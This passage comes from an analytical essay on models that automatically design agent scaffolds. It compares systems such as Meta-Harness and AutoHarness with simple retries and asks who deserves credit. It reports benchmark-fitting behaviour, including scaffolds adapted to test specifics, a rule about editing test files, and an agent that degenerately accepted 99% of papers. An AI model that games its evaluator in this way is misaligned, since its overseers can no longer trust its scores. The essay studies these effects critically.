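- The next three changed how the agent confirms that it has finished, the wording of its prompt, or how long it waits for output. All three lowered the score.
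- For the seventh, the meta agent decided to leave the existing code alone and only add something. The new scaffold runs one command before the model's first turn and puts the result in the prompt: the files present, the programming languages and package managers installed, and the available memory.

The seventh version, which performed best, adds about 80 lines to KIRA and saves the model two to four exploratory steps. The reasoning that led to it resembles a careful engineer's, and it isolated a single cause better than anything in the earlier searches did. But the result involved more trial and error than the ten scaffolds in this run, since the meta agent cited lessons from a separate, earlier search in the tenth round.

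With Claude Opus 4.6, the final scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with KIRA's 74.7% on the public leaderboard, a lead of about one and a half tasks. The best agent on the leaderboard, ForgeCode, scored 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the new scaffold scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for Goose, the best of the other listed agents, and 33.7% for KIRA.

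The search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks, so some of this lead may be luck or adaptation to the benchmark. Lee and colleagues checked the code for references to particular tasks, and point out that their human competitors also tune for this benchmark. In the workshop version, they call the result evidence of "automated benchmark adaptation" rather than of general improvement. In another run, cited in the released skill and limited to the benchmark's harder tasks, the score rose from 28.1% to 46.5%. This gain is far larger, but it was also measured on tasks used in the search.

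The searches cost far less than the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000. The workshop version reports costs of $100 to $200 for classification, about $800 for maths and about $700 for terminal tasks, excluding development and the final runs. The next section considers whether a simpler use of the same models would have gained as much.

### AutoHarness: the game as evaluator

Language models often lose games by breaking the rules. In a chess competition run by the data science site Kaggle, 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. A programmer could prevent this by writing a move checker for each game. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) have Flash write the checker instead.

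Flash has to fill in two Python functions. One proposes a random legal move for a given board, and the other decides whether a given move is legal. Each round of the search goes like this:

1. The program picks an earlier version of the code to improve. It uses a weighted random draw, much like the one in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that favours versions with a high share of legal moves.
2. The code plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, and play stops if the code crashes or makes an illegal move.
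3. The program collects up to five failures with the game's error messages. If the checker approved a move that the game rejected, both functions need repair. If the checker had correctly called the move illegal, only the first function does.
4. Flash reads the failures and rewrites the code.

The search stops when every move is legal or time runs out. During play, Flash chooses a move and the checker tests it. If the checker rejects the move, Flash gets a warning and tries again.

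The evaluator is the game's own program, which is unusually good for this because it is exact, takes almost no compute to run and needs no labelled answers. But someone had to program the rules of each game, including a test of whether a move is legal. Flash rebuilds that test by trial and error without seeing its code. A checker like this is most useful where an agent cannot safely find out whether a move is allowed by trying it.

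### The 145 games and the larger models

Lou and colleagues used the games in a collection called TextArena, except for nine that consist of free conversation. The remaining 145 include many variants, such as thirteen versions of the dice game Pig and nine of the number puzzle 2048, so they come to about 55 distinct games. On 32 games that the researchers studied more closely, the search took 14.5 rounds on average, while chess took 64.

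In fresh tests on all 145 games, the generated code made only legal moves. But when Flash chose the moves and the code only checked them, some illegal moves got through in 7 of 16 one-player games, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says the scaffold "prevents all illegal moves". In the sliding-tile Fifteen Puzzle, the checker raised the share of legal moves from 84.7% to 96.6%. Illegal moves probably got through because Flash tries kinds that the code itself never proposed, so the search never tested the checker on them.

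Flash with its checker also played 16 two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It won 56.3% of the matches and lost 38.2%. In the one-player games, a player's reward runs from 0 to 1, and the averages over 16 games were:

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with checker | 0.745 |
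| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Generated program, no model | 0.870 |

Two puzzles, Peg Jump and Rush Hour, account for two thirds of what the checker added to Flash's average. The comparison also favours the checker, because Gemini 2.5 Pro played without one and the researchers removed the lists of valid moves that some games normally display. They removed the lists to make the problem more realistic, but their prompt still told every model to choose from the valid moves listed. The results support the claim that a checker can make up for a smaller model, but not that Flash is the better player.

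### A program that plays by itself

In the last row of the table, Flash has written the whole player. The search is the same, except that the first function must now propose one of the best moves and the score takes account of success. If r is the reward at the end of the game, a version of the code gets

H = 0 after an illegal move, and H = 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise

A program that plays legally and earns half the reward gets 0.75. The search took 89 rounds on average. The finished program runs without a language model, so it costs almost nothing to use, while the GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640.

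The program's average lead over GPT-5.2 with high reasoning is fragile. The program was better in three games, GPT-5.2 in five, and they tied in eight. Without Peg Jump, where the program scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 0.429, GPT-5.2 would have the higher average. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times. Lou and colleagues did not try the method on two-player games, where a program would usually need to search through an opponent's possible replies.

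The result looks like a classic game program, the kind of system in which Chollet found only the engineer's intelligence. His argument fully applies here, since the program does no reasoning about the game while it plays. But the engineer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so most of the credit in this case goes to a model, and Chollet's argument supports the reply to the objection.

Flash showed skill in turning Minesweeper tactics into working code, but the program is weak evidence that it could discover tactics for itself. The program opens near the centre and then applies three rules of deduction. For example, if a square shows 2 and has exactly two unopened neighbours, both are mines. When the rules find no safe square, the program estimates the risk of each and picks the lowest. Experienced players know all of these tactics, and Flash's training data surely included them. The program even assumes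 that the board has ten mines, because that is a common set-up.

This program doesn't meet Chollet's harder standard of developer-aware generalisation. Flash had the game's name and description, as well as feedback from its own code's repeated failures. The finished program can play only that game. A stronger test would use games invented after Flash's training, with rules unlike those of any familiar game.

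### A scaffold built to specification, and one nobody can inspect

All the searches so far leave the design at least partly open. In *Doc2Harness*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) test the opposite skill, building a complete scaffold that people have already specified. They combined the user manuals of twelve existing coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, into one development document. They gave nineteen models this document and about 70 lines of starting code, and each model had to write the rest. A typical finished scaffold has around 16,000 lines.

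The researchers then ran each scaffold through 328 test cases. A script replaced the language model, so only the quality of the scaffold could affect the result. Scaffolds built by GPT-6 Astra passed 53.05% of the cases, averaged over three builds, and those built by the weakest model passed 27.44%. Failures were most common in functions that involve several parts of the program.

A scaffold that scores 53% can still be useful, because the researchers drew many cases from bug reports about existing products and preferred cases that separate good implementations from bad ones. A scaffold also needs few of these features to be effective, as the hundred lines of mini-SWE-agent show. The benchmark is relevant to the objection mainly as an example of models writing nearly all the code while people decide what it should do.

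The company Poetiq says its system builds scaffolds automatically. It reports that one of them raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 78.6% to 90.9% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. If these figures are right, the scaffold removed more than half of the model's errors.

This result can't answer the objection, because Poetiq has not published how it set up the search. It is therefore unclear whether the system started from scratch or from an expert's scaffold, whether its instructions named the winning techniques, or whether it practised on similar problems. How much credit people and models each deserve depends on these details. Part of the gain could also come from more attempts per problem. The result may still be a sound measure of the product's performance.

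### The seven human inputs in Meta-Harness and AutoHarness

The two systems differ most in their seed agents. AutoHarness starts from two empty functions, so Flash and the search produced everything in the finished checker. On Terminal-Bench, Meta-Harness starts from one of the best human-written agents, and the winning scaffold keeps nearly all of it. The model deserves credit for the 80 new lines and the small gain they brought, but not for the full 76.4%. In text classification, Meta-Harness's winning scaffold improved on its seeds by much more.

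Humans also contributed to the two systems in different ways. Meta-Harness's maths scaffold depends on BM25 and on half a million problems that people had collected and solved. AutoHarness gets little more than the names and descriptions of its two functions, but these reflect an important decision by Lou and colleagues, who had already worked out that illegal moves were the problem and that separate code for proposing and checking moves could solve it. Flash only had to fill in the details for each game and, in the variant that plays without a model, find a strategy.

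Both evaluators give far more information than a score. AutoHarness returns the failed moves with the game's error messages, and Meta-Harness returns every log. People wrote the games and the benchmark tasks, but neither evaluator's feedback includes instructions for fixing a failure.

Meta-Harness leaves more search decisions to the model than any earlier system here, including which scaffolds to study and which to build on. People still influence those decisions through the skill, whose text they improved by trial and error. AutoHarness keeps a conventional search with a fixed selection rule and instructs Flash to reason through each failure before rewriting the code.

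Both papers used tasks that suited their methods. Lou and colleagues excluded conversation games, where no program can decide whether a move is legal. Lee and colleagues advise users to run the search on tasks that are hard for the starting scaffold, since otherwise there is little to improve.

The base model's contribution is easier to isolate in AutoHarness than in Meta-Harness, because Flash wrote the code that helped it play, much as each model in Self-Harness edited its own scaffold. In Meta-Harness's classification and maths experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 designed scaffolds for other models, so some of the gain may come from Claude's knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried no other meta agent and don't claim that a weaker one would succeed.

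Meta-Harness held back test data for its final results in classification and maths, but not on Terminal-Bench. AutoHarness selected 32 of its 145 games for actual play, and only 16 for the program that plays without a model.

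## Whether the designed scaffolds beat simpler uses of the same model

A scaffold designed by a model can score higher than its seed for reasons that have little to do with its design. If the same model would have scored as high with a few retries, the result is weak evidence that models are good at designing scaffolds. At least four other explanations need checking:

- More attempts: a search that tests 40 scaffolds on the same tasks and reports the best one gives luck 40 chances.
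- More computation: the new scaffold may call the model many more times per task.
- Output format: the model may already have had the right answer, in a form that the scoring program rejected.
- Fitting to the benchmark: the scaffold may contain facts about the test tasks, or habits that help only under that test's rules.

The format of the answers alone can change which model scores higher. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. Under the usual exact-match scoring, the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model tended to reply in sentences such as "Marcy Playground was formed first", while the answer key contains only the band's name. When the researchers accepted such replies, the larger model scored higher. A search that uses exact matching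 can therefore gain points just by telling a model to keep its answers short, as AFlow's HotpotQA workflow did.

### Scaffold search and simple retries

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave scaffold search and simple retries the same budget of five attempts per task. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. All the methods started from the same minimal scaffold with a shell:

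- Independent attempts: the model tries each task five times and then picks an answer.
- Successive attempts: each new attempt starts with a summary of the one before.
- Shared scaffold: after each round, a meta agent revises one scaffold for all the tasks.
- Scaffold per task: the meta agent revises a separate scaffold for each task between attempts.

In one version of the experiment, nobody told the model or the meta agent whether an attempt had passed. In the other, they had the results of the official tests. These are averages over the three models, in per cent:

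| Method | Final answer correct, no test results | At least one of five attempts correct, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 68.2 | – |
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Successive attempts | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Shared scaffold | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold per task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Revising a shared scaffold without test results did slightly worse than leaving it unchanged, and revising it with test results solved fewer tasks than five independent attempts. The paper also compares the final shared scaffold's 69.7% on a single attempt with 82.0% for independent attempts. This comparison favors the independent attempts, because they counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed the official tests, while the shared scaffold had only one attempt.

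The search method in this experiment was Agentic Harness Engineering. Zhang and colleagues reported that it had earlier raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. In this experiment, the gain with GPT-5.4 was only 2.7 points, from 75.9% to 78.6%. Wang and colleagues had switched off a component that looks up scaffolds already tuned for the benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. The corrected tasks and the higher starting score may also have contributed.

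They also ran the search on 45 tasks, chose a scaffold using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the search. A test this small can't rule out a gain of a few points, but it showed none. The meta agent made sensible edits, such as adding reminders to save work early and to copy fragile files before changing them. These edits did little for the hardest tasks, which required specialist knowledge or were subject to limits that no scaffold could change.

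Games gave the opposite result. Claude Opus 4.8 played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 in VISTA, a scaffold that people had built for them. It averaged 43.3 out of 100 with the scaffold fixed, 59.3 when it could write and revise notes, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and skills. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions.

In the game TR87, Terra misjudged the size of the symbols it had to compare. When it could only keep notes, it finished one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could write tools, it wrote one that matched the symbols by their pixels and finished all six levels in 256 moves. Duke's hand-made scaffold had its great success on a variant of the same game, so a model can sometimes supply this kind of help for itself.

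Every version had the same limit of 2,000 moves, but this didn't cover reasoning or tool use, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. A second set of games had a stricter limit of 12 hours in total. Revising the scaffold during play still helped, though less. Opus 4.8's average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8.

Wang and colleagues suggest that games leave more room for a better scaffold to help and give more detailed feedback, whereas a shell is enough for most terminal tasks that the models can solve. Each successful scaffold served only the game the model wrote it for, so these scaffolds are closer to the tools that Live-SWE-agent makes during a task than to the reusable designs of Meta Agent Search.

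A reusable design can also contribute more than revision during the task. In *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes database queries and Python functions. The system first improves a shared prompt on training examples, then lets the model revise each test program after running it. The improved prompt added 7.6 points with a single attempt, and revision added another 2.0. Revision was tested only after the prompt had already prevented many errors, so these figures don't show which would help more on its own.

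Comparisons between automatically designed teams of agents and a single agent mostly agree with the terminal results. In tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues, a simple vote usually matched such teams. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, one agent working through the steps of AFlow's workflows performed as well as the workflows themselves. This makes sense if the same model plays every role, because a "planner" and a "critic" then differ only in their prompts, and one agent can follow both in turn. AFlow's design still deserves some credit for the single agent's result, since the agent followed steps that AFlow's search had found.

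### Reliability and coverage

A higher score on one attempt can mean that a model solves its usual tasks more often, or that it solves tasks it never solved before. Kim and colleagues call these elicitation and expansion. To tell them apart, they use pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. With N tasks, n attempts at each and cᵢ successes on task i, the estimate is

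pass@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all failed. At k = 1 the formula gives the average score, and at k = n it gives the share of tasks with at least one success, which is called coverage.

Take an invented test with two tasks, which two scaffolds attempt four times each:

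| Scaffold | Task A solved | Task B solved | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Optimised | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For the original scaffold, three of the six possible pairs of attempts at a task contain only failures, so its pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The optimised scaffold doubles the score at one attempt but can no longer solve task B.

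Kim and colleagues, most of them at the chip company FuriosaAI or Yonsei University, applied this measure to scaffolds from Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the designer. They compared each optimised system with the original scaffold on a stronger model, or on the same model with more reasoning. In text classification, GPT-OSS-20B ran the optimised scaffold and GPT-OSS-120B was the stronger model. The scores are percentages:

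| Task | Attempts | 20B, original | 20B, optimised | 120B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 1 | 82.08 | 84.66 | 85.08 |
| Diseases | 64 | 95.75 | 94.81 | 95.75 |
| Criminal charges | 1 | 18.86 | 44.00 | 27.95 |
| Criminal charges | 64 | 53.00 | 56.00 | 60.00 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 6.25 | 9.64 | 16.94 |
| Chemistry | 64 | 28.00 | 32.00 | 35.00 |

The clearest reversal is on criminal charges from the LawBench dataset. The smaller model with the optimised scaffold leads the larger model by 16.05 points with one attempt. The larger model overtakes it at 11 attempts and leads by 4 points at 64.

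The original scaffold solved 53 of the 100 charges cases at least once. The optimised one solved 49 of these and seven others. The 49 cases that both could solve account for 21.02 points of the 25.14-point gain in single-attempt score, so most of the improvement is elicitation of ability the model already had.

The gain still matters because retries help only if someone can tell which answer is right, and a person who asks a model to identify a criminal charge usually can't. For them, 44.00% on the first attempt is far better than 18.86%, whatever the coverage at 64 attempts. Coverage also depends on how much the attempts differ. The models ran at temperature 0, but the original scaffold drew new examples for each attempt, which gave it extra chances to come across a helpful one.

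On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B with the optimised scaffolds had a higher score than Qwen3-32B over the full question set when each had one attempt per question. On the hard questions, the optimised scaffolds added almost nothing to coverage, the share of questions solved at least once in 128 attempts. Coverage was 70.73% with the original scaffold, 70.73% to 73.17% with the optimised ones, and 78.05% for the larger model. These percentages fit a set of 41 hard questions, so the optimised scaffolds solved at most one more question than the original, and the larger model solved only two or three more than the optimised scaffolds.

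None of the 40 scaffolds from one search beat the larger model on the hard questions at any number of attempts. The researchers then repeated the search with more hard questions. This raised the one-attempt score on hard questions from 56.88% to 59.28%, close to the larger model's 59.51%, but coverage stayed at 73.17%.

Other results look more like an expansion of what the model can solve. The search raised the share of hard AppWorld tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts from 82.54% to between 88.89% and 92.06%. The same model with more reasoning also reached 92.06%. On HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-20B with its optimised scaffold solved 89.00% of questions at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 85.33% for the 120B model with the original scaffold.

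One HotpotQA question shows how a scaffold can make a new answer possible. The question is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, and answering it requires an article about George Litto. The original scaffold searched twice, but its second query only restated the question, and it never found the article in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold used the name it found in the first search as its second query. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. Retrying the original queries, however many times, would probably not have helped, because they didn't retrieve the article the model needed. Classification offers fewer such opportunities because the scaffold can only rearrange information it already has.

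The text classification scaffold did poorly on new kinds of text. With labelled examples from three new datasets, its coverage at 64 attempts was 6.00, 8.00 and 11.33 points below the original scaffold's. Kim and colleagues traced errors in the third dataset, a set of questions from bank customers, to a rule in the scaffold's code. If there are at least 30 labels and they are short, the scaffold uses a prompt that allows several answers. This suits criminal charges, since one case can involve several, but each banking question has only one correct label. When a customer wrote that they needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model gave two labels, and the scorer marked the answer wrong. Lee and colleagues' own scaffold, produced by the same method, did well on nine new datasets, so such rules can cause poor transfer but don't always.

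### What the edits repair

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined which errors such a search corrects. The study ran the same search for eight programming languages and three models. In each language, it used 20 software problems for the search and 50 others for the test. After three rounds, the new scaffolds matched or beat the hand-made mini-SWE-agent in 14 of the 24 combinations. Each search was run only once, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the new scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent in every language except Python.

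These gains are on new problems, where Wang and colleagues found none. The difference may be because problems in one language share build tools and ways of running tests, while terminal tasks have less in common.

The successful edits mostly corrected three habits: submitting code that didn't compile, submitting code without running the relevant test, and editing test files. Code that didn't compile made up 70% of these errors in C++ but less than 10% in Go. A model that can fix a bug can also run a compiler, so these scaffolds help it use abilities it already has. Yang and colleagues found no repair that required the new scaffold among the types of failure their program could detect. They don't claim that this holds for other failures.

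The rule against editing test files is partly an adaptation to the benchmark. The grader adds hidden tests after the agent finishes. If the agent has changed the same file, those tests can't be installed, and a correct repair scores zero. In ordinary software work, programmers are often supposed to update the tests when they fix a bug. The rule to compile code before submitting it is useful in both settings.

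Much of the scaffolds' content was general. When the researchers moved scaffolds unchanged from one programming language to another, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scaffolds helped in 18 of 20 pairings and kept 63% of the native scaffold's gain on average. A list of ten general guidelines, which named no particular tools, did as well as the native scaffolds in Go and JavaScript but recovered only 48% to 68% of the gain in TypeScript, C++ and Java.

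The scaffold did serious harm when transferred from JavaScript to TypeScript, the worst of the transfers. Its instructions included running the failing test but not checking that the code compiled, because JavaScript has no compile step. In C++ or Java, running the test also compiles the project, so the omission doesn't matter. TypeScript test runners often skip the compile check, and the model submitted code that passed its own tests but failed the grader's.

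### Stronger designers and stronger solvers

If good scaffold edits require much skill, stronger models should write better ones. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested this by varying which model wrote the edits and which solved the tasks. They scored each task before the writer could learn from it, so the edits could not contain its answer.

With the solvers held fixed, the best and worst of seven writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any of three benchmarks. The smallest writer, Qwen3.5-9B, produced an average gain of 3.8 points on SkillsBench, a collection of varied practical tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced a gain of 2.3. On one of these tasks, both wrote nearly the same procedure, which included a filtering step that the solver had been leaving out.

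This suggests that many models can produce much of the useful advice, in which case writing it down takes little design skill. But the writers could change only skills, prompts and notes. A small model might do much worse if it had to write a whole scaffold in code, which is what Claude does in Meta-Harness. The 3.1-point spread is also small only compared with the gaps between solvers. On SkillsBench, the best writer's gain was two and a half times the worst writer's.

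The choice of solver mattered far more. The table gives each solver's score on SWE-bench Verified before the edits and its largest gain with any of three writers:

| Solver | Score before (%) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 |

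Mid-strength models gained the most. The strongest already solved most of the problems, and the weakest made poor use of the help. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened at least one of the written skills in 25% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 did so in 96%. After opening one, Qwen3-32B followed the advice 14% of the time and Opus 76%.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that the pattern also depends on the task. They compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a much larger human-built scaffold, using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest, and was only 0.6 points with the strongest DeepSeek model.

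On ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a whole program after studying how the original behaves, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 51.68. Scaffolds can therefore still help strong models when the work is long and open-ended. Many of the automated designs in the earlier sections were tested on shorter or more routine tasks, where a strong model has less to gain from a scaffold.

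Hu and colleagues also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, which helps to separate the effect of good design from that of extra computation. With Qwen3.7-Max, helper agents for studying the original program, comparing outputs and reviewing the result raised the score by 5.91 points. Helpers for general roles such as architecture design and code generation lowered the score, though they too made many extra tool calls. Automatic summaries of old material cut the text sent to the model by 54% but lowered the score by 4.86 points. The benefit of extra computation evidently depended on how the agents used it.

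### The precedent of neural architecture search

Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks, had a similar dispute over simple baselines. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, picked network designs at random from the search spaces used by more elaborate methods, and stopped training the weak ones early. On a language benchmark and an image benchmark, this did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method at the time. A version in which the candidate networks shared weights did better still. People had built the search spaces from parts known to work well, so even a random choice from them was often good.

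The parallel is closest for AFlow. People supplied proven parts there too, and nobody has compared AFlow's search with random combinations of those parts from the same search space on MATH or MBPP. The parallel also fits the finding that Meta Agent Search produced no better designs when its meta agent could build on its earlier discoveries.

The objection that human designers supply the intelligence is weaker for searches that write free-form code. A random Python program would almost never run, let alone solve a task, so the simple baseline is a language model that proposes designs independently of one another. If these proposals do as well as an elaborate search, the search procedure deserves less credit, but the model still deserves credit for writing them. In architecture search, the same result shifted credit to the people who had defined the search space.

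A search that uses feedback can also beat independent proposals. Full logs of earlier failures let Meta-Harness far outperform independent attempts on its search tasks. But full logs don't guarantee a gain on new tasks. The meta agent that Wang and colleagues tested also had access to full logs, yet its scaffolds did no better on the 34 new terminal tasks than the scaffold it started from.

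## What people still supply across the cases, and whether this answers the objection

Even when a scaffold beats simple retries, somebody set up the search that produced it. The table below shows who or what supplied each of the seven inputs in the eight main systems. "Human" means people wrote or chose nearly all of an input, "automated" means a model or program did, and "shared" means both contributed a substantial part.

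| System | Tasks | Evaluator | Search space and parts | Seed agents | Search procedure | Base model and training text | Selection and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Human | Human | Human | Human or automated | Human | Shared | Human |
| AFlow | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Shared | Human |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Human | Human | Shared | Human | Shared | Shared | Human |
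| Hyperagents | Human | Human | Shared | Human | Shared | Shared | Human |
| Live-SWE-agent | Human | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Shared | Human |
| Self-Harness | Human | Human | Human | Human | Shared | Shared | Human |
| Meta-Harness | Human | Human | Human | Human | Shared | Shared | Human |
| AutoHarness | Human | Human | Human | Automated | Human | Shared | Human |

Several of these marks are judgement calls. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search procedure counts as shared because the agent that makes each edit is a product of earlier edits, although people wrote the fixed prompt for deciding what to edit. The base model counts as shared in every row because people wrote most of its training text and an automatic process turned that text into abilities.

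People chose the tasks, the evaluator and what to report in all eight cases. Models have taken over more of the search space and the search procedure, and some later systems rewrite their own tools or decide which earlier design to build on. Seed agents are the only human contribution that any system has done without entirely. AutoHarness starts from two empty functions, and Meta Agent Search also worked when it started with an empty archive.

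The labels don't measure how much of a solution each input contained. The seeds of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of Meta-Harness's terminal search are both labeled human, but the Darwin Gödel Machine started with a short prompt and two tools, while the terminal search started with strong agents that people had already tuned. Ren and colleagues recommend that papers report the amount and kind of human help along with computing costs, which would replace such labels with quantities.

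The checklist also leaves out the finished scaffold, and in every case a model wrote a substantial part of it. The dispute is over whether the people who supplied everything else deserve the credit for that part.

### Relocation: credit for the setup

Critics can argue that the human work has moved into the setup and that the people who did it deserve the credit for the result, because with a different evaluator or different supplied parts, the search would have produced a different scaffold or none at all.

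The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a payments company hires an engineer to reduce failed transactions. Her manager gives her last month's logs and a test that counts failures, and lets her change one program but not the database. She finds that most failures come from expired logins and writes a routine that renews them. Her solution depends on every choice the manager made, but he didn't know about the logins, and nobody would say he designed the routine.

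The case would be different if the manager had handed her a login-renewal routine and asked her to find a place for it. A useful test is how much of the solution an informed person could have worked out from the setup before the work began. They could have worked out much of AFlow's programming workflows, because people had supplied an operator that tests and repairs code. They could have worked out less of what the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, though anyone who had built a coding agent would have guessed that the seed agent needed a better way to edit files. Customising that system's prompt by hand made a large difference on paper review, but the new text mainly described the task and supplied the results, much as the manager did.

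The critics' best answer is that an engineer can question both the goal and the test. She might report that the test misses customers who give up before paying, or that the company would gain more from a clearer error message. None of the eight systems let the model change the evaluator that scored it.

In the paper-review experiment in *Hyperagents*, one agent at one point accepted 99% of papers and judged only 49% correctly. The meta agent had written code to detect when one answer dominated the predictions, and after a correction accuracy rose to 63%. It had found a fault in its own work, but it had no way to challenge the use of past conference decisions as the standard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark is biased, their system will optimise for that bias and may make it worse.

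This answer identifies a real limit, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the critics want. A junior engineer who never questions her instructions is still the author of the code she designs. Questioning a goal is a further skill, and these experiments didn't test whether the models have it, because the setups gave them no way to object. The relocation argument therefore works only where people put part of the solution into the setup rather than just defining the problem.

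### Reuse: less human work per task

If people can use one setup for many tasks, the human work behind each scaffold should shrink. Let S be the hours people spend building the search, n the number of tasks they use it for, and e the hours they spend preparing each task and its evaluator. The human work per task is then

S/n + e

Suppose, with invented figures, that the search takes 200 hours of human work plus 20 hours per task for an evaluator, while designing a scaffold by hand takes 60 hours per task in total. The two approaches take the same number of hours at five tasks. At 50 tasks, the search takes only 24 hours per task, but this figure never falls below 20 because each task still needs an evaluator.

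AutoHarness is the best evidence for reuse. It used one procedure for all its games, and each game needed little human work because it already came with a program that could judge moves. Yang and colleagues' search also produced useful scaffolds in several programming languages, and the meta agents from Hyperagents carried their skill at making improvements over to maths grading.

Some finished scaffolds have also transferred without a new search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold transferred from SWE-bench to Polyglot, and Meta-Harness's text classifier transferred to new datasets.

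Other results count against reuse. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained little from transfer in the opposite direction, from Polyglot to SWE-bench, and its hand-customised version learned nothing that helped with maths grading. Wang and colleagues found no gain on new terminal tasks, and Kim and colleagues' text classifier did worse than the original scaffold on new kinds of text. Even the transferred hyperagents' lead was no longer significant in the longer experiment.

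When one run combines several tasks, people have to decide how failure in one affects the score in the others. When Hyperagents combined paper review with robot reward design, an agent that failed the preliminary test in either domain received zero for all the remaining training tasks in both. A good paper reviewer could lose most of its score because its robot reward function didn't compile. People chose this rule to save computation, and anyone who adds a third domain has to decide whether to keep it.

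On the whole, search procedures have carried over better than the scaffolds they produced. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because changes to a scaffold may fit a benchmark's tools or a project's conventions too closely. They recommend keeping only the discoveries that work beyond the original test. Reuse is therefore a good answer to the claim that every new scaffold needs the same amount of human work, but it is no reason to expect that work to disappear.

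### Training text: designs that people had already published

Many of the designs resemble published methods, such as voting, self-criticism and exact text replacement. The most striking case is upper confidence bound selection, which the meta agent in Hyperagents wrote whenever it could edit parent selection. It also added softmax sampling, another textbook method, which favours high scores with some randomness.

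Zhang and colleagues describe the system as beginning to "autonomously rediscover" such strategies. "Recall" is probably a better word, since any large collection of technical text contains them. It probably also fits the prompt templates that one hyperagent built, which follow standard software engineering advice to avoid repeating code and to construct similar objects in one place.

This differs from the original smuggled-intelligence objection, which concerns people who studied a task and put their understanding of it into a scaffold. The inventors of upper confidence bound selection never saw Hyperagents, and their idea reached it through the base model's weights. If borrowed knowledge disqualifies the model's scaffold designs, it also disqualifies the maths and programming the model does without a scaffold. Critics can defend that position, but it applies to language models in general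 and gives no reason to distrust scaffolded scores in particular.

The objection also applies in part to people. An engineer who uses a majority vote has usually read about it, but she still gets credit for seeing that it fits the problem. The critics' best answer is that she can sometimes do more than choose well from what she has read, and that there is no evidence yet that the searches can.

To meet that standard, a design would need to satisfy three conditions. The idea should be absent from anything written before the model's training ended. It should improve results on new tasks, and removing it should remove the improvement. The reason it works should also be new, because any unusual chain of familiar steps could meet the first condition. It would be good evidence of invention if a model had come up with an idea like the clade score in the Huxley-Gödel Machine before people had described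 it, and had used it to speed up a search.

Novelty is hard to judge after the fact because almost any scaffold made of calls, loops and checks resembles earlier work. A fair test would mix designs by models with recent designs by people, hide who made each one, and ask specialists to find the closest earlier work. If the human designs had equally close predecessors, resemblance alone would be a poor reason to dismiss the models' designs. A stricter test would train a model on text with everything about agents and voting removed, then check whether it arrived at those methods by itself.

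### Regress: a level that nobody automated

Critics can also point to the regress that Zhang and colleagues tried to escape with Hyperagents. If every automated level needs another above it, people always have to supply the top one.

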